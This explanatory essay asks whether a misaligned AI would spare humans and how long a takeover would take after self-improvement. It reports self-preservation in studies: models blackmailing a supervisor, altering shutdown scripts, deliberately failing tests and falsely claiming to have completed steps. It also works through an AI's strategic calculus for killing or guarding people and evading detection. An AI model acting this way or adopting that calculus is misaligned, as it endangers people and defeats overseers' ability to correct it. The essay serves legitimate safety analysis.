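# Would a misaligned AI keep humans alive, and how long would a takeover take once AI improves itself continuously?

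## What exactly is being asked?

Developers train modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure which goals training has given a system. Since the 2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about what would happen if a system with the wrong goals became more capable than the people running it. Two linked questions recur in that debate. The first is whether such an AI, once it had the power to act on its goals, would have any reason to leave people alive, especially if they could endanger it. The second is how soon AI would take over after it starts to improve itself continuously. Published figures range from minutes to centuries.

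AI companies are now trying to build AI that improves itself. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing to automate AI research. Leading laboratories say that autonomous self-improvement is near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Perrigo (2026) notes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that the same companies warn of the dangers of self-improvement.

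### Misalignment, takeover, death and disempowerment

"Misaligned" has several meanings. The useful one for both questions is pursuing goals that the AI's developers and users did not intend and would reject. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares definitions from several philosophers, some about an AI's goals and some about its behaviour, and finds that they share the idea of something unintended, or undesirable from a human point of view. Arguments about takeover use a narrower meaning, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines as a model optimising for undesirable effects in the real world.

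An AI can become misaligned by accident. Researchers trained a simple game-playing agent to open chests with keys, and the agent learned to collect keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Misalignment doesn't require consciousness or hostility, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about catastrophic risk in general. Misalignment can also be too minor to worry about, as with the system Thorstad imagines that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A disaster can also happen without misalignment, if a group of people uses perfectly obedient AI to seize power, but that case falls outside both questions.

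A takeover happens when misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world without people's agreement. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a similar definition. It excludes power that AI systems gain by paying or trading with people, provided the AI systems largely keep their side of the deal. A takeover doesn't have to involve any deaths, since an AI could run every army, bank and communications network and still leave the whole population alive.

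Extinction means that every human dies, whereas in mass death a large share of humanity dies but some people survive. If an AI released an engineered virus in a bid for power, killed a billion people and was then defeated, that would be mass death without takeover or extinction. Going from a billion deaths to extinction is a large step, because people live scattered across the globe in very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. Extinction is also possible without a lasting takeover, because an AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human technicians would soon stop running.

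Forecasters also have to decide whom to count as dead, so two people who quote a probability of "extinction" may be counting different things. Redwood Research counts people as dead if an AI alters them without their consent so thoroughly that they effectively become someone else, but it does not count people who agree to have their brains digitised. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humanity is not yet extinct while a last generation, unable to have children, is still alive.

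People are disempowered when they survive but no longer decide what happens to the world. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates three conditions that "disempowerment" can cover. "Domination" means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. "Incapacitation" means that people lose the ability to build decent lives, for instance to find food and shelter or form friendships. "Disenfranchisement" means that humanity, as a species, loses its influence over the course of civilisation, and most writing about takeover concerns this condition.

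A disenfranchised humanity might be comfortable, even rich. It might also have become disenfranchised without any takeover, by handing one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could realistically take them back. Disenfranchisement still matters for survival because, as Bales observes, many decisions today rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and disenfranchisement removes that safeguard.

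### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive and gain resources

If an AI with ordinary goals could harm people, not building one that hates them wouldn't be enough to prevent harm. The argument that ordinary goals are dangerous enough depends on instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it serves another goal. For example, most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, not because they want to do it for its own sake.

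The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so almost any action that prevents this serves its goal better than almost any action that allows it. Extra computing power also helps it play chess, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. Competent planning towards more chess is enough to produce both behaviours, without a built-in fear of death or desire to steal.

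The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into general form with two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

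An AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own existence. The goal extends into the future, and in many possible futures the AI can do things that lead to more digits if it is still running. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer.

An AI would have a similar reason to acquire resources, since with good enough technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any goal, whether as computers, spare copies or defences. Even a modest goal can create this incentive. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but as long as the AI has no better use for the resources, it has a reason to keep checking and to acquire more resources for the checks.

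Bostrom qualifies these claims. An AI that can copy itself need not care about any particular machine or copy, and it may care more about preserving its goals than about its own survival. It may also gain little from expanding if it has no easy way to gather and use resources, or if it faces rivals of similar strength. But he concludes that in many situations, even an AI that cared only about digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources.

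Thorstad objects that an agent may decline to pursue something useful, especially if pursuing it would be catastrophic for others. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, models an AI with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality makes it more likely to preserve those desires, keep later choices open and leave less to chance, but not, in general, to seek survival or resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it has limited power to predict behaviour, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An AI within reach of takeover would be such an agent, so the argument is strongest in the case considered here, though Thorstad's objection still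 applies if the AI cares about anything besides its main goal.

### Five moments, and the time between them

"How long would a takeover take?" has no definite answer until someone fixes where the clock starts and where it stops. Five moments matter:

1. Self-improvement becomes continuous: AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, round after round, without waiting for people.
2. AI becomes superhuman: it outperforms the best people at practically all intellectual work.
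3. AI holds control: it has effectively all power over the world.
4. AI becomes self-sufficient: AI systems have enough machines, power and factories to survive and multiply if every human died.
5. The fate of people is final: either humanity has died out or its survival is no longer in doubt.

The start of continuous self-improvement may be hard to date. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a related idea, "crossover", which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains as the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its searches 10% faster, and its employees spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive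 very slightly sooner. This feedback has little effect until a product supplies most of the work that goes into its successor. Crossover is a weaker condition than continuous self-improvement, because at crossover people may still do a large minority of the work, and the AI may still have to wait for them.

AI systems are self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, proposed this definition in January 2026 as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Besides intelligence, self-sufficiency requires chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots to build and repair that industry. AI does not meet the definition if it is capable of running power plants but people still run them by hand. The newsletter also predicts a period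 in which robots do much of the work and nobody can tell how replaceable the last human workers are.

AI systems could take control either before or after they become self-sufficient. Planned Obsolescence says they could plausibly have firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. For example, an AI might command governments and banks while human crews repaired the power lines. But the newsletter also predicts that AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate themselves, because automation would be faster and cheaper. If that race went far enough, it could give AI systems an economy that could run without people before they had seized control.

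Human survival depends heavily on whether the AI takes control before or after it can do without human labour. An AI that held control but still needed that labour could not kill everyone without destroying itself. If it became self-sufficient first, people would already have lost that protection when the takeover began. Their fate could then be decided during the takeover, if killing them was part of how the AI won, or long afterwards.

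The timing question proper concerns the stretch from the start of continuous self-improvement to control. Many published durations measure something else:

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days ("fast"), months or years ("moderate"), decades or centuries ("slow") | Human-level AI | Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability | *Superintelligence 6*, on Bostrom's book |
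| Possibly within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Planned Obsolescence |
| Within 300 years | Takeover | The death of the last human | Redwood Research |

Bostrom's categories begin too early for the timing question, since in his picture AI passes human level before it reaches crossover. They also end too early, because a "fast" transition lasting two days would leave open how long the resulting system needed to gain control, let alone to replace human workers in mines and chip factories. The five to ten years in the newsletter are counted from a calendar date, so they include whatever time remains before self-improvement becomes continuous. Redwood Research needed a cut-off for counting an extinction as a result of the takeover and chose 300 years, so that figure is not a forecast.

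People can misunderstand each other about how long a takeover takes if they count different events as its end. Suppose AI begins to improve itself continuously and becomes superhuman a week later. It gains control two years after it began, depends on human workers for another fifteen years, and the last person dies a century after that. Four careful observers could say the takeover took a week, two years, seventeen years or 117 years.

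## Would an AI that sees people as a threat have reason to kill them?

Bostrom concludes that an AI would often have reason to eliminate potential threats. Whether that gives it reason to kill people depends on how dangerous they would be to it and whether killing them would be its best protection. A government that fears a rebellion can shoot the rebels, but it can also disarm them, spy on them or cut off their supplies. Its choice depends on the effort and resources each option takes and how well it works. An AI that cared nothing for people would face the same sort of choice.

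### How people could endanger an AI

The people running an AI can switch it off or retrain it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a goal-directed AI would treat either as an obstacle. Retraining leaves the AI running, but it can set back its current goal as much as shutdown would. An AI that makes paperclips would stop making them if developers retrained it to make postage stamps, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining.

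People could also build a rival AI. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people on their own might be helpless against a superintelligence, but having built one, they could build another, which could be a real problem for the AI already in charge.

Finally, people could strike back physically. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that biological and chemical weapons may not affect AI systems, so a human counter-attack would probably have to target data centres and power supplies. He adds that both sides would find it hard to predict who would win, because people and AI have never fought a war before.

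Once an AI has taken control, the people who used to run it can no longer shut it off. They may still know how to build another AI, and they can still sabotage any equipment within their reach. After a takeover, then, the case for killing people as a precaution is that they might revolt or build a rival AI.

### Killing people or guarding them

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would find it easier to kill people than to live safely alongside them. Otherwise, he argues, it would have to either make all its infrastructure robust against whatever superintelligence people built next, or monitor them closely enough to stop every such project, even as clever people tried to get around the monitoring.

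A commenter on Soares's essay replied that guarding people would take almost no resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and running them would take little energy compared with what human bodies use. The police would be more copies of the AIs and robots already found throughout the AI's society.

Rough arithmetic supports the reply, but only for an AI with abundant energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 0.8 trillion watts. Guards using the same amount would need about two quadrillionths of the sun's output, a negligible share for an AI with an economy in space. An AI limited to the roughly 20 trillion watts that civilisation uses today would have to give up about 4% of its energy for guards, and it might not have guards it could trust. The commenter assumes "impregnable" machines, but people would pose little threat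 to an AI that had those anyway.

An AI could guard against people without watching everyone all the time. If it worried about a rival AI, it could take away people's computers. Training a powerful AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, so whoever controls the factories and data centres can block a rival without controlling what each person does. This protection would weaken if people hid enough chips or found a way to build powerful AI on ordinary hardware. Similarly, the AI could guard against revolt by taking away people's weapons and their access to power grids and networks. People left alive might rearm, so this works best with some surveillance.

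If an AI attacked people to protect itself and failed, it would turn people who had been cooperating into enemies, and even a successful attack would permanently destroy whatever people were still useful for. The threat would also shrink well before everyone was dead, because a few thousand survivors without electricity or chip factories could not build a superintelligence. Fear that people will build a rival therefore gives an AI a reason to destroy human industry, and perhaps to kill on an enormous scale, but only a weak reason to hunt down everyone. Redwood Research says an AI might kill "large numbers of people (or possibly everyone)" to help it seize or keep power, and lists this among the main reasons why people might die in a takeover. It adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

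### A worked comparison

A toy calculation shows how the motive to kill depends on the AI's strength. Suppose that a secure future is worth 100 points to an AI that places no value on people for their own sake. Its expected losses are then:

- If it spares people: the chance that they defeat it × 100, plus the cost of guarding them.
- If it attacks: the chance that the attack fails × 100, plus the value of the services people would have provided.

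Here "attack" means trying to kill most or all people. In this example, guarding lowers the AI's payoff by 1 point and human services raise it by 3, but both effects are close to zero for a very strong AI. All the numbers are invented.

| AI | Risk if it waits | Risk if it attacks | Loss from sparing people | Loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 60% | 10 + 1 = 11 | 60 + 3 = 63 |
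| Middling | 10% | 2% | 10 + 1 = 11 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Very strong | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

An AI that sees people as a threat has the most reason to kill them when it could win a surprise attack but could not be confident of surviving if it left them alone. A weaker AI does far better to wait, since it would probably lose a fight. A much stronger AI would win easily but gain almost nothing, because people cannot hurt it.

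Goldstein also thinks the danger lies in a wide middle range of capability. He argues that systems much weaker than humans pose little risk, and that models of strategic conflict stop applying to dramatically stronger ones, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, makes a similar point in his reply to Soares. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for "weak" AI, by which he means something like the middling AI in the table. Such an AI might kill to carry out threats and make people back down, or because it has no other reliable way to make them harmless. For a very powerful AI, he considers the threat from humans negligible. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance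 of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion.

When the AI loses so little either way, slight preferences decide the outcome. A very strong AI that cared about people even a little would spare them, and one that mildly disliked them or wanted the land for something else might not. Christiano calls this the crux of the question. He also describes a danger that the table leaves out. An AI far stronger than people may still have other AI systems to fear. To win a war between equally strong AIs, each side might seize resources from people or expand so fast that it killed them. He considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

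The middling AI's motive could also easily disappear. With these numbers, attacking benefits the AI only if human services are worth less than 9 points to it. If it still needed people to keep its power stations running, the loss could approach 100 points.

War also destroys resources. In the model that Goldstein borrows from political science, the value of going to war is the chance of victory multiplied by the share of resources that survives. A party with even odds in a war that would destroy 20% of the resources can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total, so it does better to keep the peace if it already has more than 40%. If the middling AI's attack destroyed 20% of what it hoped to gain, a 98% chance of victory would be worth about 78 points before subtracting lost services, compared with 89 for sparing people. An AI that expected to rebuild quickly would count the damage as much smaller.

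A takeover without mass killing might be better still for the AI. Suppose the middling AI could seize weapons and data centres and then guard everyone, at a loss of 1 point. If this plan had a 3% chance of failing, counting later revolts, its expected loss would be 4 points, compared with 5 for killing, because people would go on providing services. If the chance of failing were 5%, the expected loss would be 6 points, and killing would be the better option. So an AI can have a strong reason to attack people's power and only a marginal reason, or none, to prefer killing them.

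A weak AI can also have a reason to attack if people are about to act against it. An AI that was certain to be deleted tomorrow would lose all 100 points by waiting, but would lose only 63 on average by launching an attack with a 60% chance of failure. Goldstein describes the same logic in wars between states, where a declining power sometimes attacks a rising one to avoid falling further behind. People might likewise attack an AI that was rapidly becoming more capable, and the AI might foresee this and strike first. He argues that compromise over an off switch is unusually hard because accepting one would make the AI less powerful.

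Violence is rarely the easiest way for an AI to avoid deletion, though. A weak AI could stall, lie, copy itself or make threats, and researchers can test existing models for all of these behaviors.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. From these, the model could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

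In Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", the threat of replacement was enough on its own to make models take harmful actions, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SURVAIVAL*. Models also leaked confidential documents when their goal clashed with their company's new direction, even without any threat to their own operation. Instructions against such behaviour reduced blackmail but didn't prevent it.

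In figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor 55.1% of the time when it described the situation as real, but 6.5% of the time when it said it was being evaluated. Models may behave better when they spot a test, which would mean that tests understate the danger. However, Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model said rather than assigning it a belief at random, so the runs may also have differed in other ways that made blackmail more likely.

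Palisade Research, a nonprofit, studied resistance to shutdown more directly. Its researchers asked thirteen leading models to answer a list of maths questions, fetching each one by running a command. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more questions, for instance by altering the shutdown script. Thorstad gives the results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

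He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Instructions to allow the shutdown were more revealing, cutting resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer instruction to accept shutdown even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% when the researchers wrote that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

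### Unfinished work or a wish to survive?

If clearer instructions remove most of the resistance, the original instructions may have caused it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this explanation on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a close copy of Palisade's setup. The researchers used a strict standard, under which anything except immediately running the fatal command counted as non-compliance. They ran each version 1,000 times:

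| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the maths, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it and its own copy will be wiped | 100% |

Compliance was also 100% when the shutdown message came after the model had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions. In a small replication that BlueDot published, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own tests. It never did so with clarified prompts.

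The Google DeepMind team concludes that the models were trying to finish their work under ambiguous instructions, and that Palisade's environment offers little evidence of a survival drive. Some models may also have treated the shutdown as part of the puzzle. When Gemini failed to comply without advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of cases. It failed less often after a warning, but its reasoning raised that possibility in 89% of those failures. Suspicion may therefore have made resistance more likely in this test, whereas in Anthropic's test it was associated with less blackmail.

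A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the ambiguity explanation, arguing that the models may have recognised that shutdown would stop them from finishing, and given more weight to an explicit order once they had one. The commenter added that this reasoning could grow stronger as AI systems learn to plan over longer periods, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. Another participant replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the test gives no evidence of the general tendency.

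Both can be right. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a model with maths problems to finish has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival drive. But the test shows that a plain order can outweigh that reason, at least in these models and with so little at stake. Palisade Research later demonstrated shutdown resistance in a physical robot running on a language model, in February 2026. In simulated trials of the same setup, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

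Thorstad cautions against extending Palisade's results to catastrophic cases. The test involved a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and much of the stubborn resistance came from one model out of thirteen. An AI that keeps solving maths problems after being told to stop might still accept shutdown if its actions were about to kill people. The experiment can't show whether it would, and that would depend on what else the AI cared about.

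### The newest evidence

The largest recent study, from Carnegie Mellon University, better separates the possible motives. Zhang and colleagues built 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves a decision about an AI agent to the agent itself. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report its own faulty dose checks, knowing that the report will lead to its deactivation. The researchers ran 15 models from six developers through almost 7,000 episodes and checked what each agent did with its tools as well as what it said.

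The agents acted to protect themselves in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these self-preservation cases, the step the person needed never happened. In 35% the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step, so the agents usually didn't defy the person openly.

The headline rate includes some fairly innocent behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. The researchers counted this as delay because the human had delegated the decision, though they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Some cases, such as ending a conversation too early, are explained by limited ability.

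The researchers tested what the agents were protecting by comparing pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would be harmed. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. Ambiguous instructions do not easily explain this difference. But agents also protected other things. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

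Role-play is another possible explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight for their lives, and a model might act out such a character when a scenario resembles one of those stories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, may have been following its interpretation of its assigned role when it planned to hide its actions. They note that an agent with tools can do real harm even if it is only playing a character with a survival instinct. Agents' suspicion that they are being tested explains less here than it seemed to in the earlier experiments, since telling them that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

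None of these models could have gained from attacking humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause people to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In the toy calculation, they count as weak AI systems, which would lose little by stalling and concealment and could not win an open conflict.

The calculation also implies that an AI has less reason to resist when it has less to lose by giving way. The Carnegie Mellon results mostly support this. When the agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%, but the effect varied widely between models. The share fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that resisted most often, barely changed its behaviour.

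## How long would an AI need people to keep its machines running?

In the toy calculation, human services were worth 3 points out of 100, which makes sense only for an AI that can nearly do without people. Today's AI systems depend on people to run the power plants, repair the grid and make the chips. This dependence gives people some protection until machines can do the same work. Forecasts of when that will happen range from a few years to never.

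### What stops when people stop working

The novelist Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. In 2012, a researcher cataloguing responses to AI risk could list only two published arguments that AI would always need something from humans, one of them Butler's, and asked for more. Readers suggested others, some unrelated to labour. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for example, reportedly said that people would be worth keeping as a backup, because they would build advanced machines again if all the existing ones disappeared.

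Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI that killed everyone at once in a society like today's would probably doom itself too.

Electricity is the AI's most urgent need. Data centres draw on an outside grid, and people run its power plants and manufacture replacements for its many parts when they break. Chips are a less immediate problem, because GPUs, the processors that run most large AI systems, last about five to seven years according to AI Impacts. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps spread across the world and a few key companies at each. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra traces the chain back to specialised mines for high-purity quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz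 into silicon wafers, and lithography machines then etch circuits into the wafers.

Much of the knowledge needed to keep the machines running is tacit. Engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, so an AI would need more than the machines and their manuals. AI Impacts points out that other organisations have found this local expertise difficult to copy, even when they had living experts to learn from.

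According to Cotra, to keep running, AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything that sustains them. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would need new mines, factories and power stations. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, manage the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

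AI Impacts considers four objections. First, a very capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself. But unless it had tried, its survival would depend on untested skills. Even robots with perfect hands would not guarantee success, since most people have good hands and still find particular manual skills hard to learn. Second, the AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid far more easily than lying about its goals. Third, it could enslave or persuade the workers it needed, but it would have to win over all of them, in many countries, which is harder than winning over a chosen few. Fourth, it might not care about its own destruction. In that case it probably lacks long-term goals, which gives it less reason to seize power. The group accepts that murder-suicide would still be possible.

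The answer about practising is weaker if the AI industry races to automate itself, as Cotra predicts. An AI would then practise running chip factories openly, on its owners' instructions, without raising suspicion.

A commenter on the AI Impacts essay argued more broadly that it overstates the AI's difficulties because its author never tried to solve them from the AI's position and so missed obvious partial fixes. One possible fix is to ration chips. If an AI ran 1% of its chips and stored the rest as spares, a stock that would otherwise last six years could in principle last 600, provided that stored chips did not decay. Cooling systems, power supplies and robots would fail long before then, but the AI would have more time to learn to make replacements. It could do without most of the modern economy when people died if it had enough electricity, spare parts and working robots to last until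 it had built a smaller economy of its own.

The argument that killing people would be suicide for an AI is therefore strong if the AI has no robots, and weaker if it has a few million of them and a stockpile. An AI's dependence on people would decline gradually, and an AI willing to take the risk could act while it still needed them.

### Six milestones on the way to self-sufficiency

In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the approach to self-sufficiency in terms of how much output an industry would lose without people. In farming, that loss has always been 100%. Giving up modern machines would cut harvests by well over 90%, but those machines still produce nothing without people.

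Cotra names three thresholds. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce something, however little, without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems.

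| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years of spring 2026, and possibly already passed | After supremacy in research |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of parity | After parity in production |

The two dates for parity are Cotra's medians. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) lists them alongside its author's own: early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity. His production milestone is harder to reach than Cotra's because it also covers everything involved in winning wars.

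Production parity implies production adequacy. If an industry would stop without people, removing the AI systems could not do more harm than removing the people, so parity would be impossible. Cotra's median for parity therefore implies at least even odds that machines will be able to produce AI unaided, if only barely, by mid-2032. That is close to self-sufficiency, but machines that could make some chips without people might still fail at something else a few years later.

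The difference between two median dates is a misleading estimate of the wait between the events. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up over the sequence, pushing later medians further out. In an example from Redwood Research, the author's medians for two events are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of about 1.75 years if the first happens before 2035. For the same reason, Cotra's typical wait between parity in research and parity in production is probably shorter than the two and a half years between her dates.

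She expects AI to take over production soon after research, because AI-run research would yield systems that learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. She doubts that regulation, workplace habits or physical bottlenecks would hold up the AI industry for more than a couple of years once AI had these skills.

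### Cotra and Lee on robots, repair and skill

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects that last stage to take decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Lee in Asterisk magazine, Cotra keeps to her forecast of better than even odds of self-sufficient AI within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

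Lee argues that machines can work well and still spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour and had written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he knows of no missing invention that would explain it. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects them to need years more to replace most human-driven taxis. If a humanoid robot matched the human body, he estimates it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

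Cotra and Lee disagree about what today's humanoid robots lack. Cotra suspects they lack good enough brains, as she thinks self-driving cars did. If so, better AI could use robot bodies that already exist. Lee thinks the bodies also fall short, above all the hands. A robot can dance because gross movement is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals behind human dexterity. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars supplement cameras with radar and lidar.

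Dexterous hands might matter less if people or machines redesigned the work. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. He is more worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades in many conditions and heal minor injuries on its own.

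Lee's other main reason for doubt is tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details as specific as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating those workers would be profitable. She adds that a generally intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

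Lee questions whether automating chip factories further would be profitable. He guesses that they have already automated most of their routine work and still employ people because machines sometimes need fixing in the middle of the night. Cotra replies that limited chipmaking capacity holds AI companies back, so anything that allowed more factories to open would be worth a great deal. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he is not sure that robots would allow more to open if the main shortage is expertise that nobody has written down.

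He also expects automation to stall just short of completion. For most jobs, a simple machine bolted to the floor costs less than a humanoid and lasts longer, as long as somebody brings it the parts. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand the whole system. If they automated 99% of the work and expanded output a hundredfold, they would need as many people as before.

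An AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very intelligent systems directing people and robots in lab research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some such route, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers build aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

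Lee's precedents involve human engineers and companies that could expand only as fast as their profits and regulators allowed. Cotra's forecast assumes a vast supply of AI engineers, so slow progress by delivery robots is only limited evidence against it. But her forecast also depends on those AI engineers quickly producing reliable machinery, which nobody has yet seen happen on that scale. Both say they would watch the number of humanoid robots. Cotra would also watch progress in robotic hands, and Lee would also watch cost and ease of repair.

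### The arithmetic of robot production

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Ten doublings multiply output by about 1,000, and a little over thirteen multiply it by 10,000. The table starts from either 10,000 humanoids a year, a figure Cotra uses in the debate, or 60,000, a projection for 2026.

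| Output now | Output wanted | Years if output doubles yearly | Years if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 10 million a year | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 a year | 100 million a year | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 60,000 a year | 10 million a year | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 60,000 a year | 100 million a year | 10.7 | 5.4 |

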